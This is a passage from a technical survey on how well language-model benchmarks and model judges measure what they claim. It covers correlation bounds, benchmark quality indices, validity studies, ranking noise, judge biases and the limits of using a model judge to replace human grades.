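This holds when all three correlations cover the same models. It applies to Pearson correlation and to Spearman's rho, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 or more. If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between A and C could be as low as −0.02. In a chain of four benchmarks where each correlates at 0.9 with the next, each correlation is the cosine of a 25.8-degree angle. The three angles total 77.5 degrees, so the first and last benchmarks must correlate at about 0.22 or more.

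Benchmarks A and C can each correlate with benchmark B but not with each other if B mixes two skills. Suppose B's score depends equally on algebra and on following formatting instructions, and these skills are unrelated among the models tested. If A measures only algebra and C measures only formatting, each has a correlation of 0.71 with B, but their correlation with each other is zero.

These figures describe the worst case. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, they could also correlate perfectly with each other. If A and C share nothing except what each shares with B, their correlation is the product of the two, or 0.64. Real benchmarks usually have more in common than that, since most of them reflect a model's general ability.

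Kendall's tau gives a stronger guarantee. If A and C order a pair of models differently, B must disagree with at least one of them about that pair. Without ties, tau between A and C is therefore at least a + b − 1, where a is now tau between A and B, and b is tau between B and C. If a and b are both 0.8, tau between A and C is at least 0.6, but if both are 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is 0.

The comparisons by Perlitz and colleagues include a chain that breaks even this rule. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several tests including MMLU, had a tau of 0.81 with MMLU, and MMLU had a tau of 0.76 with Chatbot Arena. If all three comparisons used the same models, the leaderboard and Chatbot Arena would have a tau of at least 0.57, but the reported figure is 0.36. Ties aside, this is possible only if the comparisons used different sets of models. Published agreement figures nearly always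 come from different sets of models, so neither bound usually applies.

### Composite scores for benchmark quality

Several groups have turned agreement and related statistics into quality scores for benchmarks. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, rated 15 benchmarks using 11 models from four families. For each benchmark they calculate three numbers:

- Agreement = the average Kendall's tau with the other benchmarks in the same subject area
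- Discriminability = (σ/s̄) · √p
- Size alignment = e^(−12v)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, s̄ is their mean, and p is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points. To find v, Qian and colleagues compare larger and smaller models of the same family on each question. It is the share of these comparisons in which the smaller model is right and the larger one is wrong. The overall score is:

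Quality = 0.3 · (Agreement + 1)/2 + 0.3 · Discriminability + 0.4 · Size alignment

The results include the best and worst of the 15:

| Benchmark | Agreement | Discriminability | Size alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
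| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 ranks first of the 15 benchmarks, although it agrees least with its peers. Much of its lead comes from its difficulty. Discriminability divides the spread of scores by their mean (σ/s̄), so a spread of 15 points gives 0.75 if the mean is 20, but only 0.2 if it is 75. Size alignment can also favour hard tests. If a large model answers half the questions correctly and a small one answers 10%, and their successes are independent, the small model wins 5% of the comparisons and the alignment score is 0.55. If the small model answers only 1% correctly, the score rises to 0.94. A question that no model answers correctly never counts against a benchmark, even if the models fail only because the answer key is wrong.

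The only input from outside the benchmarks is each model's parameter count, which sets the expected order within a family. But size is not the same as ability. A benchmark for a fault that gets worse in larger models would receive a low score for detecting it. Qian and colleagues defend the ordering by showing that larger models in each family have higher average scores, but those averages come from the same 15 benchmarks.

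Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to evaluate benchmarks raises a circularity problem. They correctly reply that discriminability and size alignment need no reference benchmark, but both still depend on each benchmark's own answer key.

They also used the two measures to pick about 35% of the questions. The ranking on this shorter test had a tau of 0.93 with the full ranking, hardly better than the 0.91 from questions picked at random. But the selected questions spread the models' scores further apart. Qwen3-32B's average rose from 69% to 92%, while the average of the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 29% to 15%. Some of the wider spread comes from the selection method, which favours questions that larger models get right and smaller ones get wrong.

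Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, cover far more ground. They collected results for 158 benchmarks from developers' technical reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index is a weighted sum:

Health = 0.326 · D + 0.357 · H + 0.316 · I

D, for discrimination, combines two measures of how far apart the models' scores are. H, for headroom, is mostly one minus the average score, with more capable models counting for more, but a fifth of it comes from projecting the trend in scores 30 days ahead. I, for impact, is based on the combined capability of the models that report a result on the benchmark. It is the square root of their share of the total capability of all the models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimate a model's capability from its win rate against other models on every benchmark except the one under review, and lower the estimate if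 the model has few results. A benchmark's own scores therefore don't directly affect the capability estimates used to rate it, but its rating still depends on scores from the other benchmarks.

Humanity's Last Exam has the highest index, 0.68. It separates models well, leaves them room to improve, and appears in the reports of 56 models. The formula doesn't account for the disputed answer keys that FutureHouse found in the benchmark. Wrong keys actually increase H, the measure of room to improve, because they lower scores. If a fifth of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models have solved everything else, H stays at about 0.2 and adds 0.07 to the index.

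One half of D has a similar weakness. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. Suppose four models score 96, 96.5, 97 and 97.5 on a benchmark of 200 questions. The range is 1.5 points and the threshold is 0.03 points, so every pair counts as different, even though neighbouring models differ by only one question. HumanEval, an old programming benchmark that Zhu, Wang and colleagues themselves class as saturated, gets a perfect 1.0 on this measure, based on four models' scores. The other half of D, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, partly corrects for this.

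Popularity has a large effect on the index. AIME 2025, which models have nearly solved, ranks 16th and has reported results for 61 models. GDPval-AA, a test based on economically valuable work, ranks 43rd and has reported results for nine. If both had the same impact score, GDPval-AA would rank higher.

The index's outside inputs are release dates and developers' decisions about which results to publish. Neither is evidence of how well models perform elsewhere, and developers have reasons to publish flattering results. As an external check, Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks. Seven reputed to be saturated averaged 0.225 on the index, and five that recent reports on leading models still use averaged 0.605. But the index already gives higher scores for headroom and for use by capable models, so the comparison mostly confirms that the formula works as designed. Zhu, Wang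 and colleagues accordingly call it face validity, not calibration against a true measure of health.

*The Measure of All Measures* proposes three metrics for a benchmark's hardness, the separation it produces between models, and its diversity of topics and languages. It also proposes a leaderboard index that gives more credit for hard items. Only the diversity metric depends on the content of the questions rather than on scores alone. None of the three metrics would show whether models that do well on a benchmark also do well outside it.

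Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, rate individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Their statistical model assumes that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or does not. The probability that it picks option k is:

P(k) = e^(b_k + dδx_k) / Σ e^(b_m + dδx_m)

The sum runs over all the options m, each of which has a basic attractiveness b. x is 1 for the option in the answer key and 0 for the rest, and δ is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The discrimination of the question is d. If four options are equally attractive and d is 2.2, a model picks the keyed option 25% of the time if it doesn't know the answer and 75% of the time if it does. If d is negative, the models that should know the answer avoid the keyed option.

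Wang and colleagues fitted this to the answers of 80% of 213 models on five benchmarks, then sorted each benchmark's questions into five groups by discrimination. Model rankings on the most discriminating group had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 with rankings on the full benchmark. The method also estimated a model's full MMLU-Pro score to within 1.2 percentage points on average, using 2.5% of the questions, about 300.

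*MetaEval* uses no information from outside the benchmarks, because d depends entirely on the models' answers and the existing answer keys. A wrong answer key could get a high d if many strong models have memorised it. The target also comes from the benchmarks, since a perfect result would match the full benchmark's score.

The most informative experiment gave extra weight to questions with high discrimination. On MMLU-Pro and a harder version of ARC, the top six models kept their places. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the reweighting changed the rank of every model in the top ten, and the leader fell to sixth. Wang and colleagues don't establish which MuSR ranking is better.

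### What 56 benchmarks measure

Psychologists have long distinguished convergent validity, which requires tests of the same thing to correlate strongly, from discriminant validity, which requires tests of different things to correlate less. A single agreement score does not separate the two. A thermometer that tracked humidity as closely as temperature would have only convergent validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They note that researchers usually check convergent validity by comparing a new test with one that has already been validated. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so the benchmark used for comparison could itself be invalid. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks.

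The researchers assigned each benchmark to one of 11 concepts, based mainly on what its developers said it measured, and ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with answer-format problems. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, and compared pairs that shared a concept with pairs that didn't.

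Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. A standard formula from educational testing gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))), where θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted held-back answers and measured how much using separate abilities increased the AUC. AUC is the chance that a prediction method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A gain near zero means one ability explains both benchmarks about as well as two.

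Correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, were often near or below zero. The average gain from separate abilities was 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety concept, compared with 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability concept. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours. Even so, when a developer reports a good result on one bias benchmark, readers learn little about how the model would score on the others.

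Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since they agreed with one another almost regardless of subject. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so these results don't show reasoning and knowledge to be separate abilities. Summarisation was the only capability that stood out from the others.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* reports uniformly high correlations between scores on 89 benchmarks across 32 models. To look for differences that these correlations might hide, it finds words in ordinary text whose predictability to a model correlates with the model's score on a given benchmark. These sets of words show finer differences between benchmarks than the score correlations do.

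How a benchmark is scored can predict its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject does. Desai and colleagues used regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Their benchmarks covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and used multiple-choice questions, exact matching of free answers, or a model judge. A shared scoring format had a coefficient of 0.275, twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used a model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the concept had no positive effect. Concept and format partly overlap in existing benchmarks, so this does not prove that judges cause the similarity. But when a developer validates one judge-scored benchmark against another, some of the agreement may come from the judging.

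Desai and colleagues then tested individual benchmarks that seemed to have the wrong label. BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct option is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that simply reasons badly. The average absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

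*AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article from September, describes Stanford research showing that BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias. 林 explains that passing depends on recognising trick questions, so a biased model can pass and an unbiased one can fail. The article quotes Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, two of Desai's co-authors, so the research it describes is very probably Desai's paper.

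Desai and colleagues use the label "reasoning" rather than "reading comprehension", but their evidence can't settle which is better because the capability benchmarks are so hard to tell apart. General ability could also explain the result, since they did not remove its influence, though they suggest that future studies should. Either way, higher BBQ accuracy may show only that a model is more capable.

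Some benchmarks do well under this method. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other tests of over-refusal than with any capability group that Desai and colleagues tried. The main patterns held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

### When a ranking can be trusted

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends them despite such faults. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In his 2025 book, Hardt argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the score of any one model. Although scores depend on the particular questions, rankings can carry over to new data, as they did when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark can guide researchers towards better methods even if nobody should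 take its scores literally.

The argument works if errors affect all models alike. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and two models would score 80 and 70 with correct keys. If each loses a fifth of its points, they score 64 and 56, and the better model still leads. But if the weaker model was trained on the benchmark and reproduces half of the wrong keys, it gains 10 points and leads 66 to 64. Audits of particular benchmarks are therefore needed to show whether real rankings stay the same when bad items are removed.

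The gaps between models also have to be larger than the noise. If two models can answer 70% and 60% of questions of a given type, a random set of 500 will rank them wrongly less than once in a thousand times, assuming their successes are unrelated. If they can answer 62% and 60%, the ranking will be wrong about a quarter of the time. A benchmark can reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still be close to useless for choosing between the top two, as Perlitz and colleagues found when they compared models of similar rank.

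*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 model judges on three benchmarks, and ten of them move by at least four places between one benchmark and another. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to 19th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 16th to fifth. One reason is that the judges' scores span only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so tiny differences on MT-Bench decide many places. The other is that MT-Bench tests agreement with human preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. More questions would reduce only the first problem. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are in the top three on all three benchmarks.

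Rankings also depend on how researchers run and weight a test. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an older evaluation project, on 14 shared benchmarks. HELM gives models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues gave none. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, where free answers had to match a label exactly. Only three models appeared in both projects, so each correlation is crude, but the drop is what one would expect if some models need examples to learn the required format. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) finds that rankings on major benchmarks can also change when researchers account for related questions that models tend to get right or wrong together.

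Hardt's defence is therefore strongest for models that are far apart, were prepared similarly for the test, and are tested under the same conditions. ImageNet came close to this in its early years, when researchers trained their models on the same set of photographs. Today's language models differ in training data, and their developers often publish scores from their own test procedures.

Even a perfectly stable ranking is useful for only some questions. A research group can use one to find out which of two training methods works better. But a ranking won't show a hospital whether the best model misreads one scan in ten or one in a thousand, or show a company whether a cheaper model in third place is good enough. Both need to know how models perform on the actual work.

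## When models grade answers, and the tests that grade the graders

The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement between judge-scored benchmarks comes from the judging. If so, the accuracy of model judges matters for every benchmark that uses them.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with grading instructions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the material under review, C is the context the judge receives, such as the question and the grading instructions, and ŷ is the verdict.

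In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. AlpacaEval uses this method to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of one fixed opponent, an older version of GPT-4, so a model that wins 483 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. Comparing every model with every other requires more judgments, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 20 make 190.

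A judge can also score one answer at a time, often against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, divides the points a model earns by the points available. To choose a judge, its developers had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area, then picked the model whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores. Scoring answers one at a time takes less work than comparing pairs, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that it can miss small differences between answers, and that scores may shift when the judge model changes.

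A model that grades answers on a ten-point scale may distinguish fewer than ten levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores separated only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10.

In the third format, the judge also receives a reference answer and decides whether the model's answer matches it. o3-mini grades Humanity's Last Exam this way. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, but if the reference answer is wrong, the judge's verdict will be wrong too.

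The result depends on both the model and the judging procedure, so Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and 15 procedures in *REIFE*.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from two equally good models, and in 20 of those pairs it picks whichever answer comes first. If model A's answers always come first, A wins those 20 pairs and half of the other 80, or 60 in total. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements.

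Length bias is a preference for longer answers, whatever their quality. AlpacaEval has a corrected version that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, compared both versions with human ratings. Kendall's tau was 0.815 without the correction and 0.869 with it. Ignoring ties, this means the corrected version ranks about three more of every 100 pairs of models in the same order as the human ratings.

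*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites several studies that found self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own answers, in model judges. Judges may also favour related models that write in a similar style. A developer that grades its new model with one of its older models therefore has reason to have another grader check the results.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists position bias and sensitivity to the wording of instructions among the faults of model judges. The size of these effects depends on the judge, the instructions and the answers, so one judge's figure is a poor guide to another's. Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could find and correct every bias one by one.

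Adding judges helps only if they have different biases. According to *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges can agree because they all reward the same surface features, and sharing a rubric structure can artificially raise their agreement.

### Where tests for judges get their labels

A test of a judge needs answers with known grades. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took hard questions that already had answer keys or software tests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

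Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit if it chooses the right answer both times, or once with a tie in the other order. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. One that picks at random each time averages 25%, and one that picks arbitrarily but chooses the same answer in both orders averages 50%.

The labels depend on the accuracy of the answer keys. If a key is wrong and GPT-4o sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes the keyed one, the pair is labelled backwards, and a judge that picks the true answer is marked wrong. Tan and colleagues used another model to remove answers that the marking program had rejected because of their format, but a wrong key could remain after that step.

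In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench, partly because the benchmark was built from pairs of answers to questions that GPT-4o itself answered inconsistently. Judges have since improved a great deal, and in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven recent ones score between 67% and 94% on JudgeBench. But the wrong answers in JudgeBench come from GPT-4o, and a judge that catches them could still miss the mistakes of a model as strong as itself. The same seven judges score only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences, although disagreement among the people may explain part of the difference between the two sets of scores.

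RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 items in six domains. It mainly tests reward models, which give an answer a numerical score that developers use to train other models, but it can also test ordinary model judges. The labels come from different sources:

| Domain | Items | How the label arises | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered request | The method, not every item |
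| Factuality | 475 | Two models agree on whether an answer is accurate | Spot checks |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies rubrics for when to refuse | Every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers | Every item |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Every item |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers write questions with several right answers | Every item |

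People checked each item in four of the domains, but these contain only 895 items, 48% of the total. In the factuality domain, a judge's answer counts as correct when it agrees with two other models. If all three make the same factual error, the judge's answer is still marked correct.

Outside the ties domain, the judge must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. This is harder than choosing between two answers. A judge that prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, ranks it above all three wrong answers only 73% of the time. Questions in the ties domain have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The judge should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green.

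The best model in the original results, a small specialised reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% but beat Skywork on mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%. Someone who used the overall average to choose between them for grading mathematics would pick the weaker judge.

Smaller judge tests can have even fewer human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 software projects. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness, since its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with another model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) acknowledges that no human audited any of its scoring decisions, though its main results don't depend on the model that did some of the matching.

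### Whether a high score makes a judge useful

Reward models have two common uses, and both can test whether a high score on RewardBench 2 predicts good performance in practice. The first is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks. They then had each of 113 reward models choose one answer per question and measured how good the chosen answers were. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

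The second use is reinforcement learning, where the reward model's scores steer the training of another model. The usual reward model assigns a score r to each answer, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 73%. The model being trained learns to write answers that score higher. Those answers may be unlike any the reward model learned from, so a reward model that chooses well among ordinary answers can still train another model poorly.

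RewardBench 2 scores predicted results less well for this use. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good models. These were roughly as good as a model trained with a standard alternative method, which reached 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their developers had built them from a different base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model.

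An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse training results. A judge test can therefore help rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones for training. The training results were themselves scores on other benchmarks, and one of these, AlpacaEval, uses a model judge.

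### When the models are close in ability

Developers often use a judge to compare two versions of nearly the same model. Xu and colleagues report that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a family of training methods, give results only from AlpacaEval. But researchers usually validate judges on models that differ widely in ability, which are much easier to rank.

Suppose a judge ranks nine models, of which three are weak, three average and three strong. It always recognises which group a model belongs to but can only guess the order within a group. Of the 36 pairs of models, 27 contain models from different groups, and the judge gets all of these right. It gets half of the other nine right on average, so its expected Kendall's tau is (31.5 − 4.5)/36, or 0.75. A developer could report this as strong agreement with humans, although the judge is no better than chance at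 comparing similar models.

The same happens with Pearson correlation. If the judge's scores equal the human scores plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge is equally accurate however much the models differ. But its correlation with the human scores falls from 0.98 to 0.45 when the standard deviation of the models' human scores falls from 15 points to 1.5.

To see how much this matters in practice, Xu and colleagues took model rankings from popular automatic evaluators and compared them with human votes in Chatbot Arena. They first calculated Kendall's tau for all the models, then only for pairs whose scores on the evaluator differed by less than a typical improvement reported in recent papers:

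| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Typical improvement | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means the evaluator and the human votes order about 93% of pairs the same way. A tau of 0.196 means they agree on about 60% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The length correction improves the overall ranking but doesn't help with close pairs.

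Xu and colleagues' conclusion that improvements this small are not meaningful is slightly too strong, because the close pairs include models only a tenth of a point apart, which no evaluator could be expected to separate. For the length-corrected AlpacaEval, tau rises to 0.517 when the pairs include all gaps below 5 points. If the gaps are evenly spread, tau is about 0.73 for gaps between 2 and 5 points, so the judge and the voters agree on roughly 87% of those pairs. A 4-point gain is therefore much better evidence than a 1-point gain.

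The human ranking has errors too. Two models that are close on AlpacaEval may also be nearly tied in Chatbot Arena, so a few more votes could reverse their order, and even a perfect judge would then have a tau below 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the arena's reliability. The models in their study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed, but the effect of a wide spread follows from arithmetic and applies to any judge.

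AlpacaEval's fixed opponent can also hide differences between models. If it beats two models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, even if one is better. Xu and colleagues showed that this problem exists even with human judges. Using 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, they ranked models by their results against a single opponent, and repeated this for ten different opponents. The tau between these rankings and the official one ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and was lowest with GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's official opponent.

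WildBench, another evaluator, averages results against three opponents. Its tau for pairs within 2 points was 0.455, which looks better but is based on fewer than 15 pairs. When Xu and colleagues gave AlpacaEval several opponents without increasing the number of comparisons, the results did not consistently improve.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that a judge can reproduce a human ranking of systems while disagreeing with people about individual answers. As a partial remedy, it recommends measuring agreement on both rankings and individual grades.

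### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model matches the judge whenever both are wrong. A therefore matches the key on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and B on 80 + 5 = 85. The judge scores A 10 points above B, although B answered 10 more questions correctly.

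A model judge can agree with experts on most answers and still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's grades match expert grades on 85% of answers, its estimate of a model's score could be 15 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 30 points between two models would guarantee the right order. To guarantee it for a gap of 2 points, agreement would have to be above 99%. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* still justifies using a model judge by citing the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

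A developer can correct a judge with a small number of human grades. Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers from a new model. Experts grade 200 more answers and pass 72% of them, but the judge passes 80% of the same 200. The judge seems to be 8 points too generous, so the corrected score is 70%. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and its formula is:

Corrected score = (1/N) Σ s̃_i + (1/n) Σ (s_j − s̃_j)

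The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge has graded, and the second covers the n answers that both the judge and an expert have graded. The judge's grade s̃ and the expert's grade s are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its grades are less informative.

The correction removes the bias on average, but the estimate still depends on the luck of the expert sample. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit of the judge by how many expert grades a developer would need to get equally precise results without it. With unlimited free grades from the judge, each expert grade is worth F grades:

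F = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades on individual answers. If ρ is 0.6, F is 1.56, so 640 expert grades combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert grades alone.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. Let b be the share of questions the model gets right and A the share of the judge's grades that match the experts'. If A is at least 0.5 but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and F is at most 2. The judge can therefore save at most half of the expert grades, no matter how many answers it grades.

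The theorem assumes pass-or-fail grades and questions drawn at random from the same population. It covers every method that gives the right score on average. It treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions the judge is more likely to misgrade.

The proof holds A and b fixed and maximizes ρ² over the kinds of judging error. A judge can err by failing right answers or by passing wrong ones, and calculus shows that the maximum is at one of two extremes. If the judge passes every wrong answer, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it fails every wrong answer, its only errors are right answers that it also fails. Since the judge errs at least as often as the model, it then fails at least as many right answers as wrong ones. At most half of the answers it fails are therefore wrong, and only experts can identify them.

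For example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44 and F is 1.8, so about 556 expert grades can replace 1,000. If the judge instead misgrades 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the developer needs about 610. A judge that passes every answer also has 90% agreement, but the developer still needs all 1,000 expert grades.

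In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. F exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In another test, the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This helped. F slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge but stayed below 2 for a stronger model.

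A sufficiently accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge makes only ε times as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong and the judge misgrades only 2% of its answers. Then ε is 0.1, and F could be as high as 20.

This can happen when an older, weaker model is under test, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, multiplying factors together to check them is much easier than finding the factors of a large number. Judging is also easy with a reliable answer key, though someone has to supply the key. The limit applies mainly to open-ended work by the newest models, where no stronger judge exists and checking is about as hard as answering.

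Ranking models can be easier than estimating their scores. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its errors affected them all in much the same way. Real judges are more accurate, but their errors follow patterns that can favour one model over another.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it passes 82% of a model's answers, the true score is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 90%. This method needs few new expert grades if the error rates carry over from earlier models. But if a new model makes subtler mistakes and the judge passes half of its wrong answers, the judge will pass 86% of the model's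 answers overall, and the formula will give 95% when the true score is still 90%.

### A judge that improves its own criteria

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a "meta-judge" that revises the criteria a judge uses. They aim to rank strong models on saturated benchmarks. They used eight models with similar scores on each of four benchmarks: HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (knowledge) and BFCL-v2 (use of software tools).

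For each task, GPT-5.5 first sorts the eight answers into rough tiers. The answers then enter a knockout tournament, arranged so that the likely best ones don't meet early. In each match, GPT-5.5 compares two answers on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and on a checklist. A program decides the winner by adding up GPT-5.5's votes on the principles, weighted by the model's stated confidence. After close matches, GPT-5.5 acts as the meta-judge and writes a more specific checklist item. On one programming task, the checklist began with a vague item about untested details. Later items covered specific points, such as whether the program rejected the decimal number 3.0 where the task required whole numbers.

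To test the method, Chen, Wu and colleagues compared its rankings with those from judging all 28 pairs for every task. The two rankings were identical on MMLU. Their Spearman correlation was 0.98 on BFCL-v2, 0.95 on HumanEval and 0.83 on GSM8K, and both methods always chose the same winner. The tournament needed about 12 calls to GPT-5.5 per task instead of 28, which cut the estimated cost on HumanEval from $174 to $59.

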